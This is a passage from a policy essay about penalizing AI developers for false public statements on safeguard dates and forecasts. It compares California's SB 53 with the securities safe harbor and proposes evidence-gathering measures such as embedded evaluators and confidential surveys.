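Suppose a developer publishes ten dates a year in good faith and misses two. If each miss cost it $1 million, it would lose $2 million a year, which it could avoid by publishing no dates. Most companies would do that, and the public would lose the eight dates that were right.

A natural alternative is to punish only statements that the company knew were false. If courts mistook an honest miss for a lie 5% of the time, the same developer would expect to pay $100,000 a year plus legal costs. That is still more than it would pay if it said nothing, but a company that needs rivals or regulators to believe its plans might accept the expense.

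California's SB 53 is stricter than the securities safe harbor, which protects a sincere forecast even if the speaker was careless. SB 53's exception also requires the statement to be reasonable. A chief executive who promised a safeguard by March without asking the engineers might therefore defeat a shareholder's suit but lose one brought by California. California's approach has some merit for statements about present safeguards, because the company can check them before it speaks. For dates and forecasts of a system's abilities, penalizing carelessness seems more likely to make companies say nothing than to improve their forecasts.

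It is difficult to prove that a company knew its statement was false. The complaint against OpenAI shows how much a state depends on documents that the company would rather not hand over. Whistleblowers, embedded evaluators and a rule requiring companies to keep their internal schedules for several years can all help. The penalty for knowingly false statements should also cover a company that knowingly leaves an outdated statement up.

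A mild penalty still gives companies no reason to speak about their plans. Regulators could give them one by surveying developers every quarter, in confidence if necessary. If a company answered "We haven't decided" about its next training run after it had already booked the chips, that answer would be knowingly false, and an embedded evaluator who had seen the booking could report it.
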